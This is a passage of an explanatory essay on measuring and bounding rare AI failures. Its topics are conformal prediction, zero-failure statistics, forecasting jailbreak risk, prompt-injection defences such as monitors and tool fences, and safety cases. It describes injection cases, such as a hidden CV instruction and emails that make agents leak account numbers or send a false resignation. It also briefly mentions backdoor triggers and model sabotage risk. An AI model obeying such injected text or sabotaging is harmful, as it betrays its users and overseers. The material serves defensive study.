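Meeting a stricter target can mean deleting many true claims, especially in reasoning, where deleting one step also removes every later step that depends on it. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, report that filtering with existing confidence scores can remove up to 60% of true claims when the target is above 90%. In one mathematics problem, the existing method deleted all 12 steps of a correct solution. The solution used a valid but uncommon technique that the model rarely repeated when it tried the problem again, so the steps received low confidence scores.

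Hittesdorf and colleagues trained a scoring rule that also uses other signals, such as a claim's place in the argument. It kept nine of the 12 steps. At a target of 97%, it kept an average of 1.76 claims per problem, compared with 0.73 under the old method, and coverage was within half a percentage point of the target. Much of the old method's loss was therefore avoidable, but the new method still removed most of each solution, since solutions contained 7.3 claims on average. At targets of 98% and 99%, it rejected every claim. The dataset had only 202 problems, and 81% of the solutions contained no errors, which left very few examples for setting such a strict threshold.

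### How 90% overall can mean 60% for one group

The guarantee has a weakness that matters more than sample size. It is marginal, so it holds on average over all cases and not for each kind of case. Suppose a hospital uses a system with 90% coverage on 900 adults and 100 children:

| Patients | Number | Right answer included | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 900 | 840 | 93.3% |
| Children | 100 | 60 | 60% |
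| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The hospital could truthfully advertise 90% coverage while the system failed four children in ten.

Gaps of this kind also appear in real tests. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write about eight kinds of subject and applied the same deletion threshold to all of them, aiming for 80% of the filtered texts to be fully correct. For Google's open model Gemma 3 12B, 88% of the filtered texts about films were fully correct, but only 65% of those about artworks were.

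Their solution is to let the threshold depend on the prompt. A small neural network predicts how strict the threshold should be, and a second calibration sample is used to correct all the predictions by a common factor. This correction is ordinary conformal prediction, so the overall guarantee holds even if the network predicts badly, and its accuracy affects only the balance between subjects. With this change, films scored 80% and artworks 81%, and the average distance from the target across the eight subjects fell from 6.45 to 0.85 percentage points.

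However, the texts were not very informative, because both versions deleted about 81% of the correct claims and left fewer than five claims per text. GPT-4o also judged the claims used for calibration, so the guarantee applies to what GPT-4o would accept as true. GPT-4o agreed fairly well with people on 40 claims that both checked, and when it was wrong, it had usually rejected a correct claim.

Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, adjust the threshold for a model that generates several answers to each question. Their system keeps a set of answers that should include at least one correct answer. The table shows coverage overall and in the worst group, with groups based mostly on estimated difficulty.

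| Test | Target | One threshold: overall / worst group | Adjusted threshold: overall / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 90% | 90.2% / 57.4% | 90.3% / 88.7% |
| School mathematics | 95% | 95.1% / 79.9% | 94.8% / 88.5% |
| Trivia questions | 70% | 69.5% / 49.3% | 68.4% / 62.8% |

For school mathematics, the adjusted threshold also cut the average set from 4.7 answers to 2.4, so fairer coverage does not always require larger sets. But coverage on the hardest problems was still more than six points below the target.

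No method can close such gaps completely because, as Ye and colleagues note, earlier work proved that a finite sample cannot give exact coverage for every individual case without further assumptions. Suppose the hospital's calibration cases include nobody with a rare combination of diseases. The sample would look the same whether the model was always right about such patients or always wrong, so the only safe output for them is a list of every possible diagnosis. The same problem arises for almost every patient if the description is detailed enough to make each one unique.

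A developer can get guarantees for a few named groups by calibrating each group separately. Each group then needs its own sample, with at least nine cases for a 90% target and 99 for a 99% target, and someone has to identify the right groups in advance.

Coverage can also change after deployment even if the model stays the same. If children rise from a tenth of the hospital's patients to half, overall coverage falls from 90% to about 77%. The hospital can recalibrate on recent patients, but it may have to wait weeks to learn the correct diagnoses. Recalibration helps less against an attacker who sends only questions that the system gets wrong, because those questions are not drawn at random from the same pool as the calibration cases.

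### What a run without failures proves

For some failures, even one in 1,000 cases is far too many. A developer might then test a system many times and see no failures at all. If the system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n$$

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run, set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

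$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it, for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who have not yet had a serious complication. A surgeon with 60 good outcomes can be 95% confident only that the complication rate is below about 5%.

To bound a failure rate at one in a million, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. If the developer fixes the fault instead, the earlier trials were run on a different system, and the fix may have introduced a new fault. The developer then has to restart the count, unless there is other evidence that the fix was harmless.

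Running three million prompts through a language model is feasible, but a person or an automatic judge also has to evaluate the three million responses. If an automatic judge misses one failure in five at random, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 3.75/*n*. If it always misses a particular kind of failure, no number of trials will reveal it. As in conformal prediction, the test prompts must also be typical of real use.

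A failure rate of one in a million may still be too high. At that rate, a service that answers a billion requests a day could have 1,000 failures a day.

### Failure rates that no test can reach

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight computer whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. At that limit, failures would be ten billion hours apart on average. Observing one failure would take about 1.1 million years with a single computer and 114 years with 10,000 running in parallel. By the rule of three, a failure-free test would have to run three times as long to support the requirement with 95% confidence.

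Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show why regulators would want a requirement like this. If one critical system on each aircraft failed catastrophically at a rate of once per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the total risk would be higher.

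They put the problem in terms of what an observer should believe after watching a system work. If the observer starts with no relevant knowledge and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another *t* hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 failure-free hours, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, but only a 0.1% chance of running another 999,000. An observer must see a billion failure-free hours before the chance of another billion reaches 50%. Strong prior evidence would shorten the test, but most of the confidence would then come from that evidence rather than from the test.

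Littlewood and Strigini examine several possible sources of such evidence and find that each adds only a little. If a company's development method has succeeded on all of its last ten projects, the same kind of calculation gives a 1 in 12 chance that it will fail on the next, far higher than one in a billion. Two programs written by separate teams are safer than one, but they do not fail independently, because an input difficult for one team is often difficult for the other. Formal proof was also little help, because in 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no class of problems for which it gave practically complete assurance. It has since advanced considerably for small programs, as the proofs about seL4 show.

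Extrapolating from past improvements does not help enough either. Butler and Finelli took a program that failed on 98% of inputs after one bug fix and on 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would bring it to the required level. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

These results depend on how often a system acts and how fast engineers can test it. A flight computer handles about ten inputs a second. If a system took only one input a day and engineers could test each in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would be 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually do more work per input, so few of them could be tested this quickly. Still, a developer can sometimes make a system testable by giving it fewer and simpler decisions to make.

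### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A clean test result does not show how close a model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, measure this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that usually refuses a dangerous request may comply once in 10,000 attempts. They call the probability that the model complies the request's elicitation probability. They can often calculate the probability of one particular harmful response without waiting for the model to produce it.

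The risk comes mainly from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and larger samples contain more extreme prompts. Jones and colleagues find that the highest probability, *Q*(*n*), in a sample of *n* prompts tends to follow a power law:

$$-\log Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k}$$

The method fits the constants *C* and *k* to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test and extrapolates to a larger number of prompts. In the made-up example below, the exponent halves each time the number of prompts rises tenfold.

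| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest prompt produces the harmful response |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10⁻², or 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10⁻¹, or 1 in 10 |

Someone who sampled one response to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failure. The trend shows that wider use would be dangerous.

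Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model generated 100,000 requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of focusing on the riskiest prompts, was too low 72% of the time.

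Small risks can also add up. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is about 63%.

These forecasts do not meet the definition of a guarantee. They have no error bounds, and the largest experiments extrapolated by a factor of at most about 1,000, while a popular chatbot may receive billions of requests. The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which is false if an attacker changes tactics. It further assumes that the trend continues, but a model with a backdoor may show no sign of rising risk until somebody uses the trigger.

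The forecasts are still more useful than a bare count of failures. For 900 clean trials, the rule of three gives only an upper bound of one in 300 on the failure rate, and this bound is the same whether or not the model came close to failing. A steep upward trend would give the developer a reason to improve the model before release.

### Too rare to measure does not mean irreducible

A developer can measure some irreducible errors easily. In the yes-or-no example, a few thousand cases would show that even the best possible system is wrong about 10% of the time.

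Other failures are too rare to measure but easy to prevent. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time. A programmer who noticed such a fault while reading the code might correct it in minutes. The correction would lower the failure rate, although no practical test would show it. Being unable to demonstrate the improvement is therefore no reason to leave a known fault in place.

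Littlewood and Strigini's follow-up article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), reports that others had used arguments like theirs to defend the aviation software standard DO-178B. The standard's supporters reasoned that since nobody could demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, it was right to certify software without such a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini reject this reasoning and also deny having set any fixed limit on what engineers can demonstrate. The limit, they say, depends on the system, the available evidence and the technology. Faster computers, for instance, had already made much longer simulated tests possible, although engineers then had to worry more about whether the simulation was correct and whether its results were judged correctly.

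Littlewood and Strigini suggest that when the evidence falls short of a requirement, society can keep the system out of use or openly accept a weaker requirement, at least at first. Accepting a weaker requirement is a political decision about acceptable risk, and people can dispute it as one. It is more honest than officially keeping the strict requirement and approving the system on evidence that cannot show the requirement is met.

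Developers can also test a safeguard when they cannot measure the rate of the accidents it prevents. The operator of the warehouse with AI-steered forklifts would need decades to measure how often they kill someone, but could push a dummy in front of a forklift 3,000 times. If the separate sensor stopped the forklift every time, the rule of three would bound the sensor's failure rate at about one in 1,000. The bound would apply to real people only if they enter the forklift's path in much the same ways as the dummy.

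## Prompt injection: an unfixed model inside a bounded system

The separate sensor stops the forklift no matter how badly the AI steers. Safeguards like this are especially useful against prompt injection, where an attacker chooses the inputs.

A language model reads one long text, the prompt, which may combine a developer's instructions, a user's request, and emails or web pages written by strangers. In a prompt injection, a stranger's text contains instructions and the model follows them. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling a recruiter's AI system to approve the application. The danger is greater with agents because they can use tools such as email and a web browser, so a hidden instruction might make them send private data to the attacker.

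### Two warnings that it may never go away

On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a warning by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research. The warning compares prompt injection with the older problem of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by telling the database which part of a query is a command and which is data.

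A language model does not separate instructions from data. It only predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can train a model to give priority to some instructions, mark untrusted text or try to detect attacks, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C therefore sees a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. Security engineers call a privileged program that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges a "confused deputy". They can usually repair such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

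This argument is based on how current models work and is not a proof about all possible models. The failure is also usually not irreducible in the sense of the Bayes error. The software that assembles the prompt can distinguish the user's words from a stranger's, so the information needed to ignore the stranger's instructions often exists, but current models do not use it reliably.

David C advises developers to assume that an attacker may gain control of every tool the model can use. Ordinary software should limit what the system can do, and a model that reads a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. Marking untrusted text makes attacks harder, but blocking known phrases does little because attackers can always rephrase them. Developers should also log failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker refining an attack. They should distrust any product that claims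 to "stop" prompt injection. A system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described the problem as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like online scams. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. Almost anything the agent reads may contain hostile text, and the agent can do much of what the user can. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting and considers deterministic guarantees, which hold every time, difficult to give.

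OpenAI tries to find attacks before outsiders do. It trained a model to attack the agent, using a simulator that shows how the agent would respond to each attempt. In one attack the attacking model found, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the new attacks. It also advises users to stay logged out of websites where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and give specific instructions.

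The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to comparing prompt injection with scams. Scams exploit human weaknesses and people can learn to recognise them, but prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that only the developer can fix. The comparison therefore shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that they should put up with the flaw. The criticism is partly fair, since OpenAI's advice does give users extra work and they cannot repair the model.

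But the same comparison can put more responsibility on the developer. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) considers a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps refunds to keep the loss small if one fools the worker.

The same distinction applies to AI agents. The model fails when it obeys a hostile instruction, and the system fails when this leads to harm. The NCSC and OpenAI give reasons to expect model failures to continue, but those reasons do not show that any particular system failure is unavoidable.

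### Six ways to restrict an agent

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same distinction. The researchers think general-purpose agents based on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. Training gives no guarantee, and people who have to confirm every action get tired and approve unsafe ones. They propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action. The table shows their six designs.

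| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger a listed action, if the text is in the user's request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | Isolated models each read one document and return something simple, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
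| Dual model | One model uses tools but never sees untrusted text, while another reads the text but has no tools | Corrupt the information that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the untrusted text | Change the data that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

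Each design gives up some flexibility. An agent that has to read an email before deciding which tool to use cannot fix its plan in advance. The designs also protect actions better than content. If a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to a manager, a malicious calendar entry cannot change the recipient, but it can change the email's text.

*Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by the security researcher Ariel Fogel about a simpler rule, Meta's "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent working without human approval should have at most two of three things in a session: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders. Fogel considers the rule helpful but incomplete, because some attacks work with only two of the three.

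### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

To prove that a design works, a developer needs a precise definition of a successful attack. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) provides one for agents that plan first and then execute. In these agents, a trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. A language model carries out the steps that need one, such as summarising. An ordinary software monitor allows or denies each tool call and each read of untrusted text.

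Under the strictest definition of security, nothing the attacker receives may depend on the user's private data. This would rule out a useful assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times, since an attacker can request a meeting too. Another definition would count every obeyed injection as a breach, even if an attacker's email only made the assistant send free times that it would have given in reply to an ordinary meeting request.

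Dongol instead compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as relatively secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent. The idea comes from research on processor flaws such as Spectre.

A leak involves two runs, *r*₁ and *r*₂, in which the user's secrets have the values σ₁ and σ₂. The attacker sends the same texts in both runs but observes different results:

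$$\mathrm{Sec}(r_1)=\sigma_1,\quad \mathrm{Sec}(r_2)=\sigma_2,\quad \mathrm{Act}(r_1)=\mathrm{Act}(r_2),\quad \mathrm{Obs}(r_1)\neq\mathrm{Obs}(r_2)$$

Sec stands for the secrets, Act for the attacker's texts and Obs for what the attacker observes. For each such leak, the reference agent must have a leak between the same two values, starting from the same memory and trusted inputs. The attacker may send the reference agent a different text, so a genuine meeting request to the reference agent can match an injected order to send the free times. But if the assistant also holds a password reset code and an injection makes it send the code, the assistant is not relatively secure, because no email would get the code from the reference agent.

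A weakness of the definition is that it considers which values an attacker can tell apart but not how much the attacker learns at once. Suppose the plan lets anyone guess a four-digit code and replies "right" or "wrong". The definition would allow an injection that revealed the whole code, because an attacker could already tell any two codes apart by guessing one of them. Dongol gives a stricter version that rejects this case.

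### Withdrawing a tool before the agent reads

Dongol's simplest example is an agent that summarises an email for a user called Alice. Its plan is to look up her account number, read the email and write the summary. The agent can also fetch web pages, although the plan doesn't call for it. The email comes from an attacker and contains a hidden instruction to send the account number to the attacker's website.

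A fence is a rule in the monitor that withdraws certain tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. The table compares three versions of the agent, each run once with the account number 1111 and once with 2222.

| Step | Reference agent | Real agent, no fence | Real agent, with fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the account number | Attacker sees nothing | Attacker sees nothing | Attacker sees nothing |
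| Read the email | Web tool stays available | Web tool stays available | Monitor withdraws the web tool |
| Obey the hidden instruction | Never happens | Attacker receives 1111 or 2222 | Monitor denies the request |
| Write the summary | Alice sees it | Alice sees it | Alice sees it |

The model obeys the attacker whether or not the fence is in place. Without the fence, the attacker can tell the two account numbers apart, which is impossible with the reference agent, so the system fails. The fence prevents this failure because the attacker sees nothing in either run.

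Dongol proves that this works for every plan, provided the fence covers every tool that an injection could call and no later input restores access to those tools. The attacker may choose which texts the model treats as instructions and when it obeys them, as long as the timing is fixed in advance and each obeyed instruction leads to a single tool call.

The proof follows the real agent and the reference agent side by side:

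1. Before the first untrusted read, the model has no hostile instruction to obey, so both agents do the same thing.
2. After that read, they differ only when the real agent attempts an injected call.
3. The monitor denies the call. The attacker sees nothing, and the plan has not moved on, so the reference agent can simply wait.
4. Both agents then take the next step of the plan together.

Every finished run of the real agent therefore has a matching run of the reference agent in which the attacker sees the same messages in the same order. This also satisfies the stricter version of the definition. Dongol produced the formal proofs with help from Claude Code, and the proof checker Isabelle verified them.

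If the agent reads the email and looks up the account number before withdrawing the tool, the model can obey the email while the tool is still available. If Alice approves the use of the email tool, the agent can use up her approval on an injected message before it sends her reply. If she approves the exact text, the agent can send nothing else, although an attacker who can time the reply may still learn something.

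Dongol also shows that marking untrusted text gives no guarantee unless one assumes the model respects the marks. This agrees with David C's view that marking makes attacks harder but does not prevent them.

### Assumptions, exclusions and lost function

The theorem is about a mathematical model of an agent. It applies to real software only if seven assumptions hold:

- A trusted program runs the plan, so the language model cannot skip or change a step.
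- The language model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor.
- Untrusted text reaches the language model only after the monitor has allowed the read.
- The attacker cannot see any effect of a denied request, such as an error message.
- The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps. Showing Alice the summary must not load an image from the attacker's website, for instance.
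- A new session erases everything the language model has kept from earlier untrusted text.
- The attacker cannot write to trusted sources. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers is not a trusted source.

The theorem covers only leaks, so it doesn't apply to the false resignation letter, from which the attacker learned nothing. A fence around the email tool would have blocked that letter too. The theorem also excludes timing attacks, groups of agents, planner mistakes, and tools, such as search engines, whose replies depend on the request. Nor does it cover a model that looks at a secret before deciding whether to obey, or injected programs whose changes to the agent's memory persist.

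The most important exclusion is any agent whose model chooses each action as it goes. Such an agent has no fixed plan, so there is no reference agent to compare it with. Many agents that browse the web work this way, because they have no access to a page's contents until they open it.

The fence does not interfere with Alice's task, because summarising an email does not require the web. If she had asked the agent to reply to the email, withdrawing the email tool would have made the task impossible. Relative security does not measure this loss, because the reference agent has the same monitor and loses the tool too. A monitor that denied everything would be perfectly secure but useless, so developers have to test separately whether the agent still does its job.

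An agent can recover some of the lost function. If it handles many emails, it can get its tools back by starting a new session for each one. It can also ask for approval of the exact message it wants to send. For tasks like Alice's, a developer who left the web tool available would find it hard to argue under ALARP that removing it was too burdensome.

### What developers do now

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that restricts or turns off features an attacker could use to extract data. The setting came to business plans in February 2026 and began reaching personal accounts in June. It limits web browsing to saved copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It turns some features off completely because OpenAI cannot give strong guarantees for them.

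Users of Lockdown Mode give up a lot, since they lose the agent mode and the research tool. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* also warns that the setting does not guarantee against data leaks. Companies may leave risky apps switched on, and the setting does not restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A hostile file can also still make an answer wrong.

For users who leave Lockdown Mode off, OpenAI relies on training and a check called Safe Url. If Safe Url detects that the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, it blocks the transfer or asks the user first. This limits the harm from a model failure, but only when the check recognises the information.

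Google combines fixed limits with judgements by AI models. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a browser agent that may read some websites, may read and act on others, and has no access to the rest. A second model, which never sees the untrusted pages, checks whether each action serves the user's goal. Ordinary software requires confirmation before the agent opens any site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks. The browser can enforce the boundaries between websites, but a model helps decide which websites are relevant and may choose wrongly. The version Google launched was simpler and did not keep a separate list of read-only sites.

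Such boundaries matter once an injection succeeds. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, from the University of Washington, demonstrates an attack on ChatGPT Atlas that steals data from one website through another. It finds that the preconditions for the attack also exist in Chrome's agent and two others.

Anthropic relies mostly on training and monitoring to defend against prompt injection. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a browser agent that no longer needs the user's approval for every action. Detectors scan web content for attacks, and a classifier blocks actions that do not match the user's request. Business customers can also set a fixed limit by restricting the agent to approved websites.

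Training has made models much more resistant to prompt injection. Without additional safeguards, attacks that reached the model in Anthropic's current test succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. With the detectors and the classifier, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. OpenAI used an automated attacker to train GPT-5.6 and reports that the later GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust.

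The failure rate still depends heavily on where the attack comes from. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a rate of about 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol when the attack came directly through the chat, but 3.77% when it was hidden in content the agent processed.

Observing no successful attacks doesn't guarantee safety either. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with the safeguards on. Even if these were a random sample of real attacks, we could conclude only that the success rate was below about 2.3%, with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. Real attackers also adapt to the defence. Dongol cites experiments by Nasr et al. in which adaptive attacks got past 12 defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero.

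*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times over. Deployed agents remain vulnerable. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026).

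Whether a 0.3% success rate is tolerable depends on what the agent can do and how often an attacker can try. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A shopper whose agent can only fill a basket might accept that risk, but a company whose agent can change its payroll probably should not. On David C's advice, the company would have to restrict the agent's access or do the job without a language model.

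## Safety cases and how they handle residual risk

A company that gives an AI agent access to its payroll, even with tight limits on what the agent can do, has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and justify that decision to others. Engineers in several dangerous industries present this kind of justification in a safety case, and AI developers have recently started to do the same for their most capable models.

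### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with one main claim about the system. Its writers divide this into smaller claims until they have evidence for each, such as test results or an audit. They then argue why the evidence is relevant and sufficient. Buhl and colleagues (2024) add in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the main claim must be about an outcome, so it is not enough to claim that the developer followed a standard or used the best available tests. The case must also state the conditions under which the argument holds.

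The table shows a short, made-up case for a developer that wants to offer a new model on its own website for six months.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | For these six months, the risk that the model helps somebody make a biological weapon is acceptably low |
| Claim 1 | A filter stops almost all requests for dangerous help |
| Evidence for claim 1 | Testers made 3,000 attempts to get past the filter, and three succeeded |
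| Claim 2 | The company usually closes an attacker's account before an attempt succeeds |
| Evidence for claim 2 | In a drill, staff closed every test account within 20 attempts |
| Argument | If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 20 attempts have about a 2% chance |
| Residual risk | Somebody gets past the filter and receives useful help before the company closes the account |
| Owner | The chief executive, who can withdraw the model |
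| Reason for accepting the risk | A stricter filter would have stopped two of the three successful attempts, but it also refuses a fifth of ordinary questions from medical researchers |
| Next review | After six months, or as soon as an outsider gets past the filter |

Because the argument is written out, a reviewer can find its weak points. The 2% figure is for one account. An attacker who opened 50 accounts could make 1,000 attempts and would have about a 63% chance of success, so the developer also needs evidence that attackers cannot easily open new accounts. The reason for accepting the risk is also weak, because the developer could apply the stricter filter to everybody except verified medical researchers. If that is practical, the chief executive has accepted a risk that the developer could have reduced.

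Some published safety case outlines for AI go straight from a claim to the evidence, without an argument connecting them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan describe one for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack.

They also stress that every residual risk needs an owner, who decides whether to accept it or do more to reduce it. In their example, a developer cannot remove all weapons-related knowledge from a model, so it trains the model on human feedback and adds further safeguards. The owner accepts that this training may make the model more likely to flatter users. The example is incomplete because it covers only a side effect of a safeguard. The owner would also need to know how much help with weapons the model might still give, and why that is acceptable.

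### The Nimrod: a safety case that missed the fatal hazard

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had touched a very hot air pipe inside the aircraft.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the Nimrod only the year before the accident, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to his summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a careful safety case would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the accident. But the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and they treated the case as paperwork.

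The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, from the regulator of British military flying, lists several of the errors:

| What the safety case claimed | What was true |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and put out a fire in that part of the aircraft | That part had no such system |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
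| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some sections had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988 |

If the last claim referred to all the couplings on an aircraft together, 30 leaks a year would have required 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,400 aircraft flying day and night. Anyone with the maintenance records could have seen the figure was wrong.

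The fuel most likely came from an overflow during air-to-air refuelling, rather than a leak, and probably escaped through a valve just ahead of the compartment with the hot pipe. The valve and the pipe were both working as designed, so more reliable parts would not have helped. Earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape from the valve and seep back in further along the aircraft. But as Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write the safety case, and few people there knew it existed.

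The safety case listed the fatal fire hazard as H73, but nobody had properly analysed it. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including H73, and did not tell its customer how many there were. The ministry's team later classified H73 as "tolerable" without a sound basis. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", making them shorter, and giving a major role to the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also agreed with two York engineers that a case should argue that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry reviewed risk cases and rejected them. A new name would probably have made little difference, since the Nimrod team had a list of hazards and still did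 not examine the most important one.

### How the method reached AI

British nuclear sites have needed safety cases since 1965. The offshore oil industry followed after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Regulators set goals and operators have to show how they meet them, an approach that suits new technologies that don't yet have detailed rules.

Two papers applied safety cases to advanced AI in 2024. Clymer et al. focused on catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, while Buhl et al. considered a wider range of hazards. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research priority that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks.

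One of the institute's first outlines was an inability argument, in which a developer argues that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to cause the harm. This is the simplest kind of safety case, but it stops working as models improve. Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. Developers of such models have to rely more on safeguards, or on evidence that the models will not misuse their abilities.

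### What developers' risk reports conclude

Anthropic has published a series of risk reports that serve much the same purpose as safety cases. Several assess sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic judged this risk very low, but not completely negligible, for Claude Opus 4. It reached almost the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

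Anthropic's risk rating rose to "low" in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic says it changed the rating because it became less certain after companies disclosed how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The rating thus depends both on how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are and on how sure it is, so readers can't tell from the rating alone which of the two has changed.

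Verbal ratings also leave the size of the risk unclear. One reader may take "very low" to mean one in 100 and another one in 100,000, a thousandfold difference that matters a lot when the outcome is a catastrophe. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected a summary that rated the alignment risk of its latest models "low" when the main text rated it "very low".

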